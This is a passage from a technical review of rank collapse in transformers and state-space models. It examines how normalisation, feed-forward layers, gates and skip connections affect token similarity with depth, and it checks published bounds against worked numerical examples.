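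and normalisation rescales the result to length 1. The table follows a second token that starts at (−1, 0), with w = 2.

| Layers passed | Second token, no normalisation | μ | Second token, with normalisation | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.12 | (−0.707, −0.707) | 1.31 |
| 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.90 | (−0.533, −0.846) | 1.36 |
| 3 | (−0.125, 0.125) | 0.63 | (−0.505, −0.863) | 1.37 |
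| 4 | (−0.063, 0.438) | 0.40 | (−0.501, −0.866) | 1.37 |
| 10 | (−0.001, 0.979) | 0.015 | (−0.500, −0.866) | 1.37 |

Without normalisation, the second token ends at (0, 1), where the first token is. With normalisation, it settles at (−1/w, −√(1 − 1/w²)), which is (−0.5, −0.866) here. At that point, the first token adds 0.5 to the second entry of the average and the value matrix subtracts 0.5, so half of the old token remains. Normalisation doubles it, so the same cancellation happens at the next layer. Without the doubling, the second token is half as long at the next layer, so the value matrix subtracts only 0.25 while the first token still adds 0.5.

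The outcome depends on where the second token starts. For w = 2, starting directions covering 150 of the 360 degrees lead to (−0.5, −0.866), and nearly all the others lead to collapse. If the second token starts at (1, 0), for instance, the cosine between the two tokens reaches 0.9985 after three layers.

The tokens that stay apart also point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.87 for w = 2 and −0.995 for w = 10. The token matrix has rank two, but its stable rank is 1.07 for w = 2 and approaches 1 as w grows. This pair would therefore look collapsed when measured by stable rank but far apart when measured by μ.

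This can also happen with full attention. If the value matrix doubles the second entry, the normalised tokens (1, a) and (1, −a) move towards opposite vectors when a starts above about 1.10, and towards the same vector when a starts below that.

### Equilibria of every rank

Wu and colleagues extended their example to any number of tokens. They proved that under a causal mask with normalisation, some weights give the network at least 2^k equilibria of rank k, for every k from 1 to the smaller of N and d. An equilibrium is a set of tokens that a layer leaves unchanged. With these weights, the tokens also do not approach a rank-one matrix for a set of inputs of non-zero measure.

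The construction again uses uniform attention, and its value matrix has ones on the diagonal and w just above it. If the first N − k + 1 tokens all equal (0, …, 0, 1), each of the remaining k − 1 tokens can settle in a position that adds one dimension. If w is at least N, all of these equilibria exist for the same weights, so the input alone determines which one the network can reach.

This disproves the claim that normalisation can never matter, but it doesn't show that normalisation usually prevents collapse. The convergence analysis follows one token at a time and assumes that all earlier tokens have settled. In more than two dimensions, it doesn't prove convergence to any particular equilibrium. In simulations, Wu and colleagues found the equilibria stable in certain directions, but only relatively small regions of starting points led to them. They also chose the weights in the proof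 by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find similar ones.

### Does normalisation preserve rank?

In April 2026, *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* returned to a position close to that of Dong and colleagues. It claims that layer normalisation is exactly "rank-neutral", so it neither causes nor mitigates rank collapse. Its theorem concerns affine rank, the rank of the differences between the tokens and one chosen token. Affine rank is 0 for identical tokens, 1 for tokens on a line and 2 for tokens in a plane.

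Rescaling tokens to length 1 can raise their affine rank. The tokens (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) lie on a line. Their differences from the first token are (0, 1) and (0, 2), which are proportional, so the affine rank is 1. Rescaling gives (1, 0), (0.707, 0.707) and (0.447, 0.894), which lie on an arc of the unit circle. The differences from the first are now (−0.293, 0.707) and (−0.553, 0.894), which aren't proportional, so the affine rank rises to 2.

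The theorem covers full normalisation, including mean subtraction, under four conditions. The tokens (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, −2) satisfy all four. They lie on a line and each already has mean zero, but normalisation again raises their affine rank from 1 to 2. The proof does not account for tokens on a line or plane that misses the origin, where rescaling can move the tokens onto a curve.

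Layer normalisation's rescaling step does not change ordinary matrix rank, because multiplying each row by a non-zero number cannot change which rows are linearly independent. For example, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) form a matrix of rank two before and after rescaling. Subtracting the mean entry can lower the rank by one, though the theorem's conditions exclude this case. The tokens (10, 11, 9) and (10, 9, 11) have a cosine of 0.99 and form a matrix of rank two. Subtracting the mean entry from each gives (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), so the rank falls to one even though the tokens now point in opposite directions.

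Normalisation can determine whether the network collapses even when each normalisation step preserves matrix rank. In the two-token example, the mixing matrix, the value matrix and the rescaling are all invertible, so the token matrix has rank two after any finite number of layers, with or without normalisation. As the number of layers grows, however, it approaches a rank-one matrix only without normalisation.

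Normalisation affects that limit by giving short token vectors more influence over the next layer's average. For example, the equal-weight average of (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) points almost entirely along the first vector, but once both are rescaled to length 1, their average points halfway between them. Normalisation also changes the attention scores when the query and key matrices are not zero.

Wu and colleagues proved that with layer normalisation and suitable value matrices, some inputs never collapse. But the 2026 paper interprets their results as being only about the speed of collapse, and concludes that normalisation cannot prevent it.

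### What happened in BERT

Wu and colleagues compared five variants of BERT: attention alone, attention with skip connections, attention with normalisation, attention with both, and the complete transformer. In randomly initialised networks, adding normalisation to attention was enough to make μ settle well above zero under all four masks, and μ showed no downward trend even in a network with 128 layers, 12 heads and 768 entries per token. In pretrained networks, normalisation helped in combination with the other components. Skip connections without normalisation made μ unstable, particularly in deeper layers.

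Part of this effect concerns only vector length, because normalisation stops small initial weights from shrinking the tokens and therefore μ. A stable μ doesn't guarantee diverse tokens. For example, if 128 tokens each have length √768, the usual convention, μ = 10 corresponds to an alignment of 0.999.

Slow mixing could explain why μ stays high under the two local masks once the vectors stop shrinking, but the result is harder to explain under full or causal attention. A wide random value matrix approximately preserves the angles between a moderate number of tokens, so it should behave much like an orthogonal matrix. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, normalisation sets every token to a standard length and leaves the cosines between tokens unchanged, while attention with small initial weights pushes those cosines to 1.

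Work on random value matrices with skip connections points the same way. Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, drew a new random value matrix for every layer, kept the queries and keys fixed, and normalised each token after the skip connection's addition. They scaled each attention update by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, and let L go to infinity. If the score of one token for another is β times their cosine, two tokens always end up either identical or opposite, and the opposite outcome is possible only if

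cosh(2β) > d − 2,

where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. With 4 entries per token, β must exceed 0.66, and with 768 entries it must exceed 3.67. At realistic widths, random value matrices therefore keep two tokens apart only when attention is sharp. In simulations with 4 to 10 entries and 40,000 runs per setting, Fedorov and colleagues found a transition close to the predicted threshold. Opposite pairs also persisted in their simulations with more than two tokens, although the proof covers only two.

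Dropout is one possible explanation for the stable μ in random BERT networks. It sets random entries to zero during training, and common software leaves it on in a new model unless the user turns it off. Dropout would introduce new differences between tokens at every layer, and normalisation would keep them from shrinking. Measuring token alignment with dropout switched off would test this.

### Where the normalisation sits

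Without skip connections, placing normalisation before or after attention makes little difference, because the same operations alternate either way and only the two ends of the stack differ. Wu and colleagues accordingly state that their collapse theorem covers both arrangements.

With skip connections, the placement of normalisation affects how quickly tokens converge. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared post-norm and pre-norm in a continuous-time model with identity query, key and value matrices. Post-norm rescales every token to length 1 after each addition, so every layer can turn a token equally easily. In pre-norm, tokens grow longer with depth, so an update of the same size turns them by a smaller angle.

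If all tokens start perpendicular, 1 − τ eventually shrinks as e^(−2t) with post-norm but only as 1/t² with pre-norm, where t is depth. The tokens cluster in both cases, so Karagodin and colleagues describe normalisation as regulating the speed of clustering. In their theory of untrained transformers, Giorlandino and Goldt found that collapse comes much later with pre-norm. Wang and colleagues also measured vanishing gradients in the earlier layers of deep, collapsing post-norm models.

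### The bound for feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer is Lipschitz with constant Λ if it never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of Λ. It maps identical tokens to identical tokens, so it can increase their deviation from a shared row by at most that factor. Dong and colleagues used this to extend their theorem. With a feed-forward layer after every attention layer, cΛ replaces the constant c in the earlier bound:

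‖R_L‖₁,∞ ≤ (cΛ)^((3^L − 1)/2) s^(3^L).

The bound falls to zero when √(cΛ) · s is below 1, so quadrupling Λ halves the largest starting deviation s for which the theorem guarantees collapse. Dong and colleagues concluded that more powerful feed-forward layers slow convergence. They also warned that a large Λ makes a model more sensitive to small changes in its input and may make it harder to train.

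As with masks, a larger upper bound doesn't prove slower collapse. For example, the function x + 99·max(0, x − 1) has a Lipschitz constant of 100 but leaves every number up to 1 unchanged. If all entries of all tokens stay below 1, a network with this function collapses at the same rate as one without it. A layer that multiplies every token by 100 has the same constant. It raises μ a hundredfold but leaves the relative measure unchanged, and a following normalisation cancels the scaling.

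Under full attention, no fixed Λ can prevent collapse once the tokens are close enough together. For example, if attention cubes a small deviation and the feed-forward layer multiplies the result by 10, a deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.01 after one layer and 0.00001 after two. Feed-forward layers can only keep the tokens from getting that close. Under a causal mask, attention only about halves a small difference between the first two tokens, so a feed-forward layer could offset the collapse by more than doubling that difference relative to what the tokens share.

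Dong and colleagues' experiments are also inconclusive, because feed-forward layers clearly slowed convergence in the circle test but not in the language models.

### Random feed-forward layers bring tokens together

At random initialisation, it is possible to calculate what a feed-forward layer does to the angle between two tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt include this step in their theory for layers with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two tokens of equal length have cosine ρ, and the layer is wide and has no biases, their cosine afterwards is

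f(ρ) = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π.

| Cosine before | Cosine after |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.5 | 0.609 |
| 0.9 | 0.910 |
| 0.99 | 0.9903 |

The layer brings the tokens closer in every case. Writing ρ as cos θ shows that this holds for any pair:

f(ρ) − ρ = (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π,

which is positive for every angle θ above zero. The reason is that ReLU makes all hidden values non-negative, which gives even perpendicular tokens something in common. Random biases increase the cosine further by adding the same vector to every token.

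The effect is much weaker than that of attention. Five such layers raise the cosine between perpendicular tokens from 0 to 0.74, and a hundred raise it to about 0.996. In a long sequence, nearly uniform attention can raise a small positive cosine almost to 1 in a single layer. The slope of f at ρ = 1 is exactly 1, so a random ReLU layer barely changes the angle between tokens that are already close and cannot undo the collapse that attention causes.

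Other random layers can push tokens apart. With an activation function such as tanh and large enough weights, small differences between vectors grow from layer to layer. The boundary between growth and decay is called the edge of chaos. Giorlandino and Goldt recommend initialising feed-forward layers at this boundary, together with a modified form of attention, so that differences between tokens can survive at any depth.

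Trained feed-forward layers need not follow the ReLU formula either, because their weights are no longer random. A bias can remove the vector that the tokens share. For example, subtracting 10 from the first entry of (10, 1) and (10, −1) gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which raises the relative measure from 0.10 to 1. ReLU can also increase the rank. Mapping each one-entry token x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)) turns the tokens −1, 0 and 1 into (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), which raises the rank of the token matrix from one to two. Both operations work only if the tokens still differ, and the bias must match the shared vector, which can change from one input to the next.

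## Collapse in state-space models, and the role of gates

Unrolling the recurrence of a state-space model (SSM) gives a lower triangular mixing matrix M. For j ≤ i, its entries are

Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢ Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ.

Token j enters the hidden state through Bⱼ, is multiplied by A at each later token, and contributes to output i through Cᵢ. The averaging argument that explains collapse in self-attention doesn't carry over directly, because the rows of M need not sum to one and the product of C and B can be negative.

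### Three tokens with decay α

Let A equal α at every step and let CB = 1. For three tokens,

M = [[1, 0, 0], [α, 1, 0], [α², α, 1]].

After K such layers and nothing else, the tokens are

x₁,

Kαx₁ + x₂,

½K(K + 1)α²x₁ + Kαx₂ + x₃.

The table starts from three perpendicular tokens of length 1, with α = 0.5. Each layer adds more of the first token to the later ones, so all three end up pointing in the first token's direction. Their lengths differ more and more, because the second token's length grows like K and the third's like K².

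| Layers passed | Token alignment, no normalisation | Relative measure, no normalisation | Token alignment, with normalisation | Relative measure, with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.999 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.9996 | 0.80 | 1.000 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |

Normalisation makes the rows of the token matrix converge to the same vector, and it makes their directions converge much faster. Without it, the matrix still approaches rank one, but its rows don't become equal. The second token keeps growing, so adding αx₁ turns it less at each layer, and its angle to the first token shrinks only roughly in proportion to 1/K over K layers. Normalisation resets the token's length to 1 at each layer, so the angle eventually shrinks by a factor of 1 + α per layer.

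### Shared and alternating patterns

In a long sequence, the same layer multiplies a pattern that is equal at every token by about 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α), and a pattern that alternates in sign by about 1/(1 + α). For α = 0.99 these factors are about 100 and 0.5, so one layer increases the part shared by all tokens about 200-fold relative to the alternating part. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for time-invariant SSMs in continuous time, that the layer's response falls to zero as the frequency of the pattern rises. This makes the layer a low-pass filter under the paper's definition.

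Negative weights can reverse the effect. A layer with two state entries, one with A = 0 and one with A = 0.5, can output

yₜ = xₜ − 0.5(xₜ + 0.5xₜ₋₁ + 0.25xₜ₋₂ + …).

Given identical tokens x, the layer returns x/2, x/4, x/8 and so on. The component shared by all tokens shrinks toward zero along the sequence, while a pattern that alternates in sign keeps about two thirds of its size.

Many SSMs also use a separate mixing matrix for each channel (entry of the token vector). Suppose tokens have two channels, with decays of 0.9 and 0.1, and the first token is (0.71, 0.71). With CB = 1 in both channels and normalisation after every layer, the second token converges to the direction (0.9, 0.1). Its cosine similarity with the first token is 0.78 in the limit, so the two tokens stay distinct at any depth.

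### Bounds for time-invariant and unnormalised selective SSMs

Arangath Joseph and colleagues derived bounds for SSMs without skip connections or gates, using one mixing matrix for all channels. If every layer of a time-invariant SSM has the same M, then

μ(X_K) ≤ ‖M‖^K ‖X₀‖_F,

where ‖M‖ is the largest singular value of M. This guarantees exponential decay when ‖M‖ is below 1, but in that case the whole token matrix shrinks to zero, including the part that tokens share. With M = 0.5I, for example, μ halves at every layer and the relative measure never changes.

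They found no collapse in S4D, a time-invariant SSM. They trained a 32-layer model on CIFAR-10 and computed the relative measure on 32 of the images. It stayed high even after they removed both the skip connections and normalisation. They attribute this to the large norms of the trained matrices, which make the bound uninformative. But a large norm doesn't keep tokens distinct, because multiplying an averaging matrix by 10 raises its norm tenfold without changing the relative collapse. Another possible explanation is that S4D uses a separate mixing matrix for each channel.

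In a selective SSM, B and C are linear functions of the current token. With a constant decay α,

Mᵢⱼ = αⁱ⁻ʲ xᵢ W_C W_Bᵀ xⱼᵀ.

M is quadratic in the tokens and the layer then applies it to the tokens, so a layer's output is at most proportional to the cube of its input. With c = √N ‖W_C W_Bᵀ‖_F, repeating this over K layers gives

μ(X_K) ≤ c^((3^K − 1)/2) ‖X₀‖_F^(3^K).

(The published version has a smaller exponent on c, because one step of the proof drops a factor of three.) The decay is doubly exponential when √c · ‖X₀‖_F is below 1.

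The SSM bound cubes the whole matrix, whereas the bound in Dong and colleagues' theorem for attention cubes only the deviation between tokens, because softmax cancels what all tokens have in common. For example, if two perpendicular tokens have length 0.5 and W_C W_Bᵀ is the identity, their lengths fall to 0.125, 0.002 and 0.000000007 over three layers, but they remain perpendicular and the relative measure stays at 0.71.

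### The bound for selective SSMs with normalisation

Normalisation rules out this kind of shrinkage, so a bound on μ then concerns the angles between tokens. For selective SSMs with normalisation, Arangath Joseph and colleagues state that

μ(X_K) ≤ √N (1 − c²λ_min²α^(2N))^K,

where c is now a lower bound on the dot product of any two starting tokens. The theorem and its proof assume the following:

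- The network has no skip connections, gates or feed-forward layers, and normalisation scales every token to length 1.
- All layers have the same weights. Only B and C depend on the input, while A equals a constant α of at most 1.
- c is positive, and the smallest starting dot product is below 1.
- λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W_B W_Cᵀ, is positive.
- Every row of M sums to at least one.
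- λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the same symmetric part, is at most 1/N. This condition appears only in the proof.

The conditions on the row sums and on λ_max contradict each other. The only non-zero entry in the first row of M is M₁₁, which is at most λ_max and therefore at most 1/N. For any sequence of two or more tokens, that row sums to less than one.

The condition on λ_min is also hard to meet. If the hidden state has fewer entries than a token, W_B maps some token direction to zero, so λ_min cannot be positive. In the SSMs that Arangath Joseph and colleagues trained for other experiments, the state had 64 entries and the tokens had 128 or 256.

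Another step assumes that a mixing weight is at least α^N λ_min times the dot product of the two tokens. This can fail when the eigenvalues of W_C W_Bᵀ differ. If this matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, the tokens (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a dot product of 0.28, but the weight between them is −0.8 before decay.

Two smaller errors affect the formula. In the proof, 1 minus the smallest dot product shrinks by the given factor per layer. μ is proportional to the square root of that quantity, so the exponent should be K/2. The paper also gives the condition for collapse as λ_min being at most 2/(c²α^(2N)), but the factor has absolute value below 1 only if λ_min is below √2/(cα^N). For c = 0.5, α = 0.99 and N = 128, the paper's limit is 105 and the second limit is 10.

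A similar result holds under simpler conditions. If all entries of M on and below the diagonal are positive, dividing each row by its sum changes only the length of the corresponding output token, which normalisation resets. The SSM therefore produces the same tokens as normalised causal attention with weights Mᵢⱼ/ΣₖMᵢₖ. Wu and colleagues' theorem for causal attention then implies that μ falls at least as fast as (1 − ε²)^(K/2) if no two starting tokens have a negative cosine and every weight stays above some ε. The rows of M can have any sums, but these entries must be positive, and in a trained SSM they may not be.

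The published bound also becomes extremely weak for long sequences. At α = 0.99, α^(2N) is about 0.08 for 128 tokens but about 10⁻¹⁸ for 2,048. Even with cλ_min = 1, the bound for the longer sequence barely changes over any realistic number of layers.

Actual collapse can be much faster. If the weights are αⁱ⁻ʲ, with normalisation, differences between tokens eventually shrink by a factor of 1.99 per layer at any sequence length. This shrinkage starts after a delay, because each layer moves information forward by about 99 tokens on average, so the first token's influence needs about 20 layers to reach the end of a 2,048-token sequence.

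### How a gate can keep tokens apart

The bounds leave out the gate. If oᵢ is the output of the recurrence for token i and g is the gate function, the gated output is

oᵢ ⊙ g(xᵢ),

where ⊙ means multiplication of matching entries. The gate depends on the token's own input, so it provides a route around the mixing step, as a skip connection does. Suppose the recurrence returns (1, 1) for both of two tokens, and their gates are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The gated tokens are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), with a cosine of only 0.22. More generally, if mixing makes all rows equal to a vector o without zeros, the gated matrix has the same rank as the matrix of gate values.

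Identical inputs produce identical gates, so a gate can pass on differences between inputs but cannot create them. How well it passes them on depends on the weights, which set the gate's input. Mamba-2 computes its gate with the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). Gate inputs of 0.05 and 0.15 give values that differ by a factor of about three, while inputs of 4.95 and 5.05 give values only 2% apart.

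Arangath Joseph and colleagues tested the gate in a pretrained Mamba-2 model with 64 layers and about two billion parameters. They ran 32 Wikipedia excerpts through four versions of the model and computed the relative measure at each layer.

| Gate | Normalisation | Relative measure across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No collapse |
| Yes | No | No collapse, but a sudden increase |
| No | Yes | Approaches zero, especially in later layers |
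| No | No | Falls at first, then rises sharply |

When normalisation is present, whether the model collapses depends on the gate. The two versions without normalisation are harder to interpret, because their rising curves indicate instability but don't show that the tokens became more diverse. In the three-token example, the relative measure rises from 0.51 to 0.80 because one token outgrows the others, even though the tokens become almost parallel.

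The experiment has other limits. The model was trained with the gate, so removing it gives every later layer unfamiliar inputs, as in the experiments that removed skip connections from trained transformers. It is unclear whether the four versions kept their skip connections. The excerpts went through BERT's tokenizer, but *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* lists Mamba-2 as using GPT-NeoX's tokens. If so, the model would have received unrelated word pieces instead of the Wikipedia text. Comparing the four versions is still valid because they all received the same input, but the curves may look different on real text.

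There is no proof that gates prevent collapse in general, and they do not always prevent it. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth* constructs a Mamba-2 block with a gate, normalisation and a skip connection in which two tokens with a small initial difference still converge. The construction uses the same block at every layer and makes each update very small.

Gates on attention provide some further evidence. In *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026), a gated model kept 73% of its initial token diversity after 16 layers, compared with 51% for the same model without gates. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) instead attributes the benefits of such gates to the non-linear step they add between the value and output matrices, and to their mostly small values, which make the output sparse. Better performance with a gate is therefore not evidence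 that the gate prevented collapse.

### Forgetting and smoothing

Wang, Cai and colleagues connect smoothing in SSMs to a second weakness, recency bias. If every entry of A lies between 0 and 1 and the largest is A_max, the influence of token s on output t is at most proportional to A_max^(t − s). With A_max = 0.99, this power is about 0.00004 for tokens 1,000 positions apart. A gate on the output changes the bound only by a constant factor.

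Raising A reduces forgetting but makes the hidden states more alike. Let A_min be the smallest entry of A, and let Δ be the weight that the recurrence gives to a new input. If A + Δ is at most 1 and the inputs to each state entry include values on both sides of zero, then over T tokens Wang, Cai and colleagues prove that

largest gap between states ≤ (1 − A_min^(T−1)) × largest gap between inputs.

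For A_min = 0.99, the factor is 0.72 at 128 tokens and about 1 − 10⁻⁹ at 2,048, so this bound also weakens as the sequence gets longer. It applies to the states within one layer, not to the tokens after many layers. The paper adds that the condition on the sign of the inputs is unnecessary when A + Δ = 1, but this is false for a recurrence that starts from a state of zero. With A = Δ = 0.5, three identical inputs of 1 give states of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875.

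The paper also compares this rate with the bound for causal attention and concludes that SSMs smooth faster. Comparing two upper bounds cannot establish this, but the paper's measurements are consistent with it. In the deeper layers, the squared relative measure fell faster in a pretrained Mamba model with 1.4 billion parameters than in Pythia, a transformer of the same size.

Wang, Cai and colleagues looked for smoothing because of an earlier experiment in which they trained Mamba models with 16 to 72 layers. Adding layers reduced the loss at first, especially with longer contexts, but beyond a certain depth the loss rose again. With 2,048-token contexts, models with more than 48 layers did worse than those with 16. Smoothing is one possible cause, though very deep models can also be harder to optimise.

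The proposed remedy, polarisation, fixes one entry of A at 1, which preserves past information without decay, and another at 0, which keeps only the current token. In a test of recalling values from 256 key–value pairs, going from two to four layers lowered standard Mamba's accuracy from 36.0% to 33.5%. With polarisation, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.6%. The test measures recall rather than token similarity, and four layers are too few to show much about collapse with depth.

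Poor recall in an SSM can also have causes unrelated to either bias. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba-2 models a name to look up before showing them a phone book, so the models only had to store one number. They still performed poorly on long phone books. The selection gates, which control what enters the hidden state and are separate from the output gate, depend on the current token's vector. That vector didn't reflect whether the entry matched the name until nearly ten layers in, and many of the layers that store the number come before that point. Changing the selection gates for only the number's ten digits could raise accuracy to nearly 100% or reduce it to nearly zero.

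The decay in a selective SSM also varies with the text. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) found that repeated inputs make Mamba forget faster, and that the model can favour early tokens as well as recent ones. A bound with one constant α leaves out both effects.

### Linear attention, hybrids and trained models

Linear attention replaces the softmax with a product of query and key features, which lets it run as a recurrence with A = 1. Dividing each output by the sum of its weights makes the rows of M sum to one, so if the weights are positive, the convergence results for causal attention apply. Many versions omit this division and behave like the SSMs above. *MHLA* (2026) uses the term "global context collapse" for a different problem, which is that the rank of M cannot exceed the number of features, however long the sequence. This limits how the layer can combine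 tokens, but it doesn't make the tokens identical.

With skip connections, the size of the tokens can again be mistaken for their similarity. Vo, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying the Token Dynamics of Deep Selective State Space Models*, analysed Mamba in continuous depth, with a skip connection but no normalisation or gate. They proved that tokens with a single entry all either shrink to zero or diverge, depending on the sign of the product of the B and C weights. A token matrix with one column always has rank one, so the result concerns only the size of the tokens. In the slow form of divergence, different tokens grow at different rates.

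*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth* compared complete pretrained models: six transformers, nine SSMs and related recurrent models, and six hybrids that combine recurrence with attention. At the output, the transformers kept on average 87% of their peak effective rank, the recurrent models 55% and the hybrids 56%. The recurrent models varied widely by design. The Mamba and Mamba-2 models kept 30–36%, while DeltaNet, which uses a different update rule for its hidden state, kept 93%.

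The order was reversed in untrained 24-layer networks with random weights, where the final effective rank was 0.91 of its maximum for Mamba and between 0.16 and 0.27 for transformers. The low values in trained Mamba models therefore come from training, not from recurrence alone. They also don't necessarily mean that tokens became more alike. In one Mamba-2 model run on news articles, the normalised effective rank fell from 0.42 at layer 19 to 0.17 at the output, while the average cosine between token positions fell slightly, from 0.95 to 0.91.

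## How skip connections keep tokens apart, and how strong they must be

A gate lets a token's own input influence its output after mixing. A skip connection does this more directly by adding the input, multiplied by the skip strength λ, to the output. In the first two-token example, however, a skip connection with λ = 1 only slowed the relative convergence. How well a skip connection keeps tokens apart depends on its strength relative to what attention adds, and on the number of layers.

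### Paths that bypass layers

With skip connections, a path through the network can take one of the H heads at each layer or bypass the layer. A path of length l goes through a head in l of the L layers, so there are

C(L, l) · H^l

such paths, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has one path of length 0, 144 of length 1 and 9,504 of length 2, out of 23 trillion in total.

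The path of length 0 delivers the input unchanged. Dong and colleagues used it to prove that, for infinitely many choices of weights, the output deviates from identical rows at least as much as the input does. This holds at any depth and for any bound β on the weights, however small. The proof requires only that what the attention layers add be orthogonal to the input. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, so the attention layers add nothing and the network returns its input.

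In a less trivial example, the attention layers write only into entries of the token vectors that are zero in the input, so they cannot cancel the differences already there. But the claim does not establish whether ordinary weights behave this way. It also concerns absolute deviation, which can grow while the tokens become relatively more alike, as in the two-token example.

Dong and colleagues also derived an upper bound for networks with skip connections, but they call the bound "vacuously large". For L layers of H heads, it is at least (2H)^L times the starting deviation, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ times for 12 layers of 12 heads. They left a tight lower bound as an open problem.

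### Short paths against long ones

Dong and colleagues suggested that short paths keep the tokens distinct, because their theorem implies that long paths lose the differences between tokens very quickly. But the theorem doesn't fully apply to networks with skip connections. Later layers in these networks receive tokens that still differ, so their mixing matrices need not become more uniform. A long path still multiplies many averaging matrices together, but the differences between tokens may shrink only exponentially along it.

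To test how useful paths of different lengths are, they trained complete models on three tasks:

- **Memorisation.** The model learned a random binary label for every token in 500 English sentences, using 6 layers of 2 heads.
- **Sorting.** The model put 8 letters, drawn from an alphabet of 10, in alphabetical order. It also had 6 layers of 2 heads.
- **Convex hull.** Given 10 points in the plane, the model predicted which of them lie on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. It had 6 layers of 3 heads.

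After training, they sampled paths of one length, added up their outputs, normalised the sum and measured the accuracy of the predictions. Paths of length 1 scored above 0.8 on memorisation, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull. Accuracy fell with length until it was little better than guessing. The path of length 0, which best preserves the differences between tokens, was also useless on its own, probably because it carries no information from other tokens.

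Dong and colleagues concluded that a transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. The test only partly supports this, because the model learned to use the sum of all its paths, and a long path may make a small correction that is useless on its own. A sample of fixed size also covers a smaller share of the paths at some lengths than at others, since a model with 6 layers of 2 heads has 12 paths of length 1 but 240 of length 4. The test also didn't measure how similar the tokens on each path were, so long paths may have failed for reasons other than collapse.

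### How fast tokens align in an untrained network

Giorlandino and Goldt's theory of untrained transformers gives a rate for a simple case. As before, q is the squared length of a token and p the dot product of two different tokens, both divided by d. Suppose that attention is uniform, as it is in long sequences when the initial query and key weights are below the critical scale β_c. Every token then receives the same average, whose squared length and dot products are all p. If the value weights have unit scale, the random value matrix leaves these quantities unchanged but makes the update uncorrelated with the input. The contributions of the two therefore simply add:

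q′ = p + λ²q, p′ = p + λ²p.

With post-norm, q starts each layer at 1 and p equals the token alignment τ. Dividing p′ by q′ gives the new alignment,

τ′ = τ(1 + λ²)/(τ + λ²),

which is easier to follow in the form

(1 − τ′)/τ′ = λ²/(1 + λ²) · (1 − τ)/τ.

Each layer thus multiplies (1 − τ)/τ by the same factor, which is one half at λ = 1. If the alignment τ starts at 0.1, the ratio falls from 9 to 0.0022 in 12 layers, and τ reaches 0.998.

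This factor follows from the path picture. Uniform attention erases all differences between tokens, so only the path that bypasses every layer preserves them, and it multiplies their squared size by λ^(2L). The component that tokens share passes along every path. With one head per layer, paths of length l contribute C(L, l) · λ^(2(L − l)) to its squared size, and these contributions sum to (1 + λ²)^L. The factor for L layers is therefore λ^(2L) / (1 + λ²)^L.

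The table shows the alignment after 12 and 60 layers, starting from 0.1 and without feed-forward layers.

| Skip strength λ | Factor per layer | Alignment after 12 layers | Alignment after 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.998 | above 0.9999 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | above 0.9999 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| √L | 0.92 for L = 12, 0.98 for L = 60 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

If the value weights have scale σ_v instead of 1, the factor becomes λ²/(σ_v² + λ²). It depends only on the ratio of λ to σ_v, so halving the value weights helps keep the tokens apart as much as doubling the skip strength does.

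Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and How to Make Them Go Deep*, found the same rate by a different route, without assuming uniform attention. They track token diversity, which is the square of the relative measure r. For λ = 1 and a symmetric mixing matrix whose second-largest eigenvalue has absolute value δ, each layer divides the expected diversity by at least about

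1 + (1 − r²)(1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²).

When tokens are already close, each layer divides their diversity by about 1.6 if δ = 0.5 and by 2 if δ = 0. Attention becomes more even as tokens align, so δ tends to fall toward 0 and the diversity eventually halves at every layer.

In an untrained vision transformer with 20 blocks, given 64 random tokens of 512 entries, similarity came close to its maximum before block 15. The simple formula predicts about the same. The tokens' shared part starts at about 1/64 of their total squared size, and halving the ratio 15 times raises that fraction to 0.998. Tokens also became almost identical in BERT and ALBERT models extended to 100 layers with default initial weights.

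Pre-norm slows the alignment because the tokens grow longer with depth. In the simple model with λ = 1, each layer adds the same amount to q and p, so q − p never changes. It follows that

1 − τ_L = (1 − τ₀)/q_L,

where q_L grows by less than 1 per layer. An alignment of 0.1 rises to 0.89 after 12 layers and 0.98 after 60. The tokens still align, but the remaining difference 1 − τ shrinks only in proportion to 1/L instead of halving at each layer.

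### Making the skip strength grow with depth

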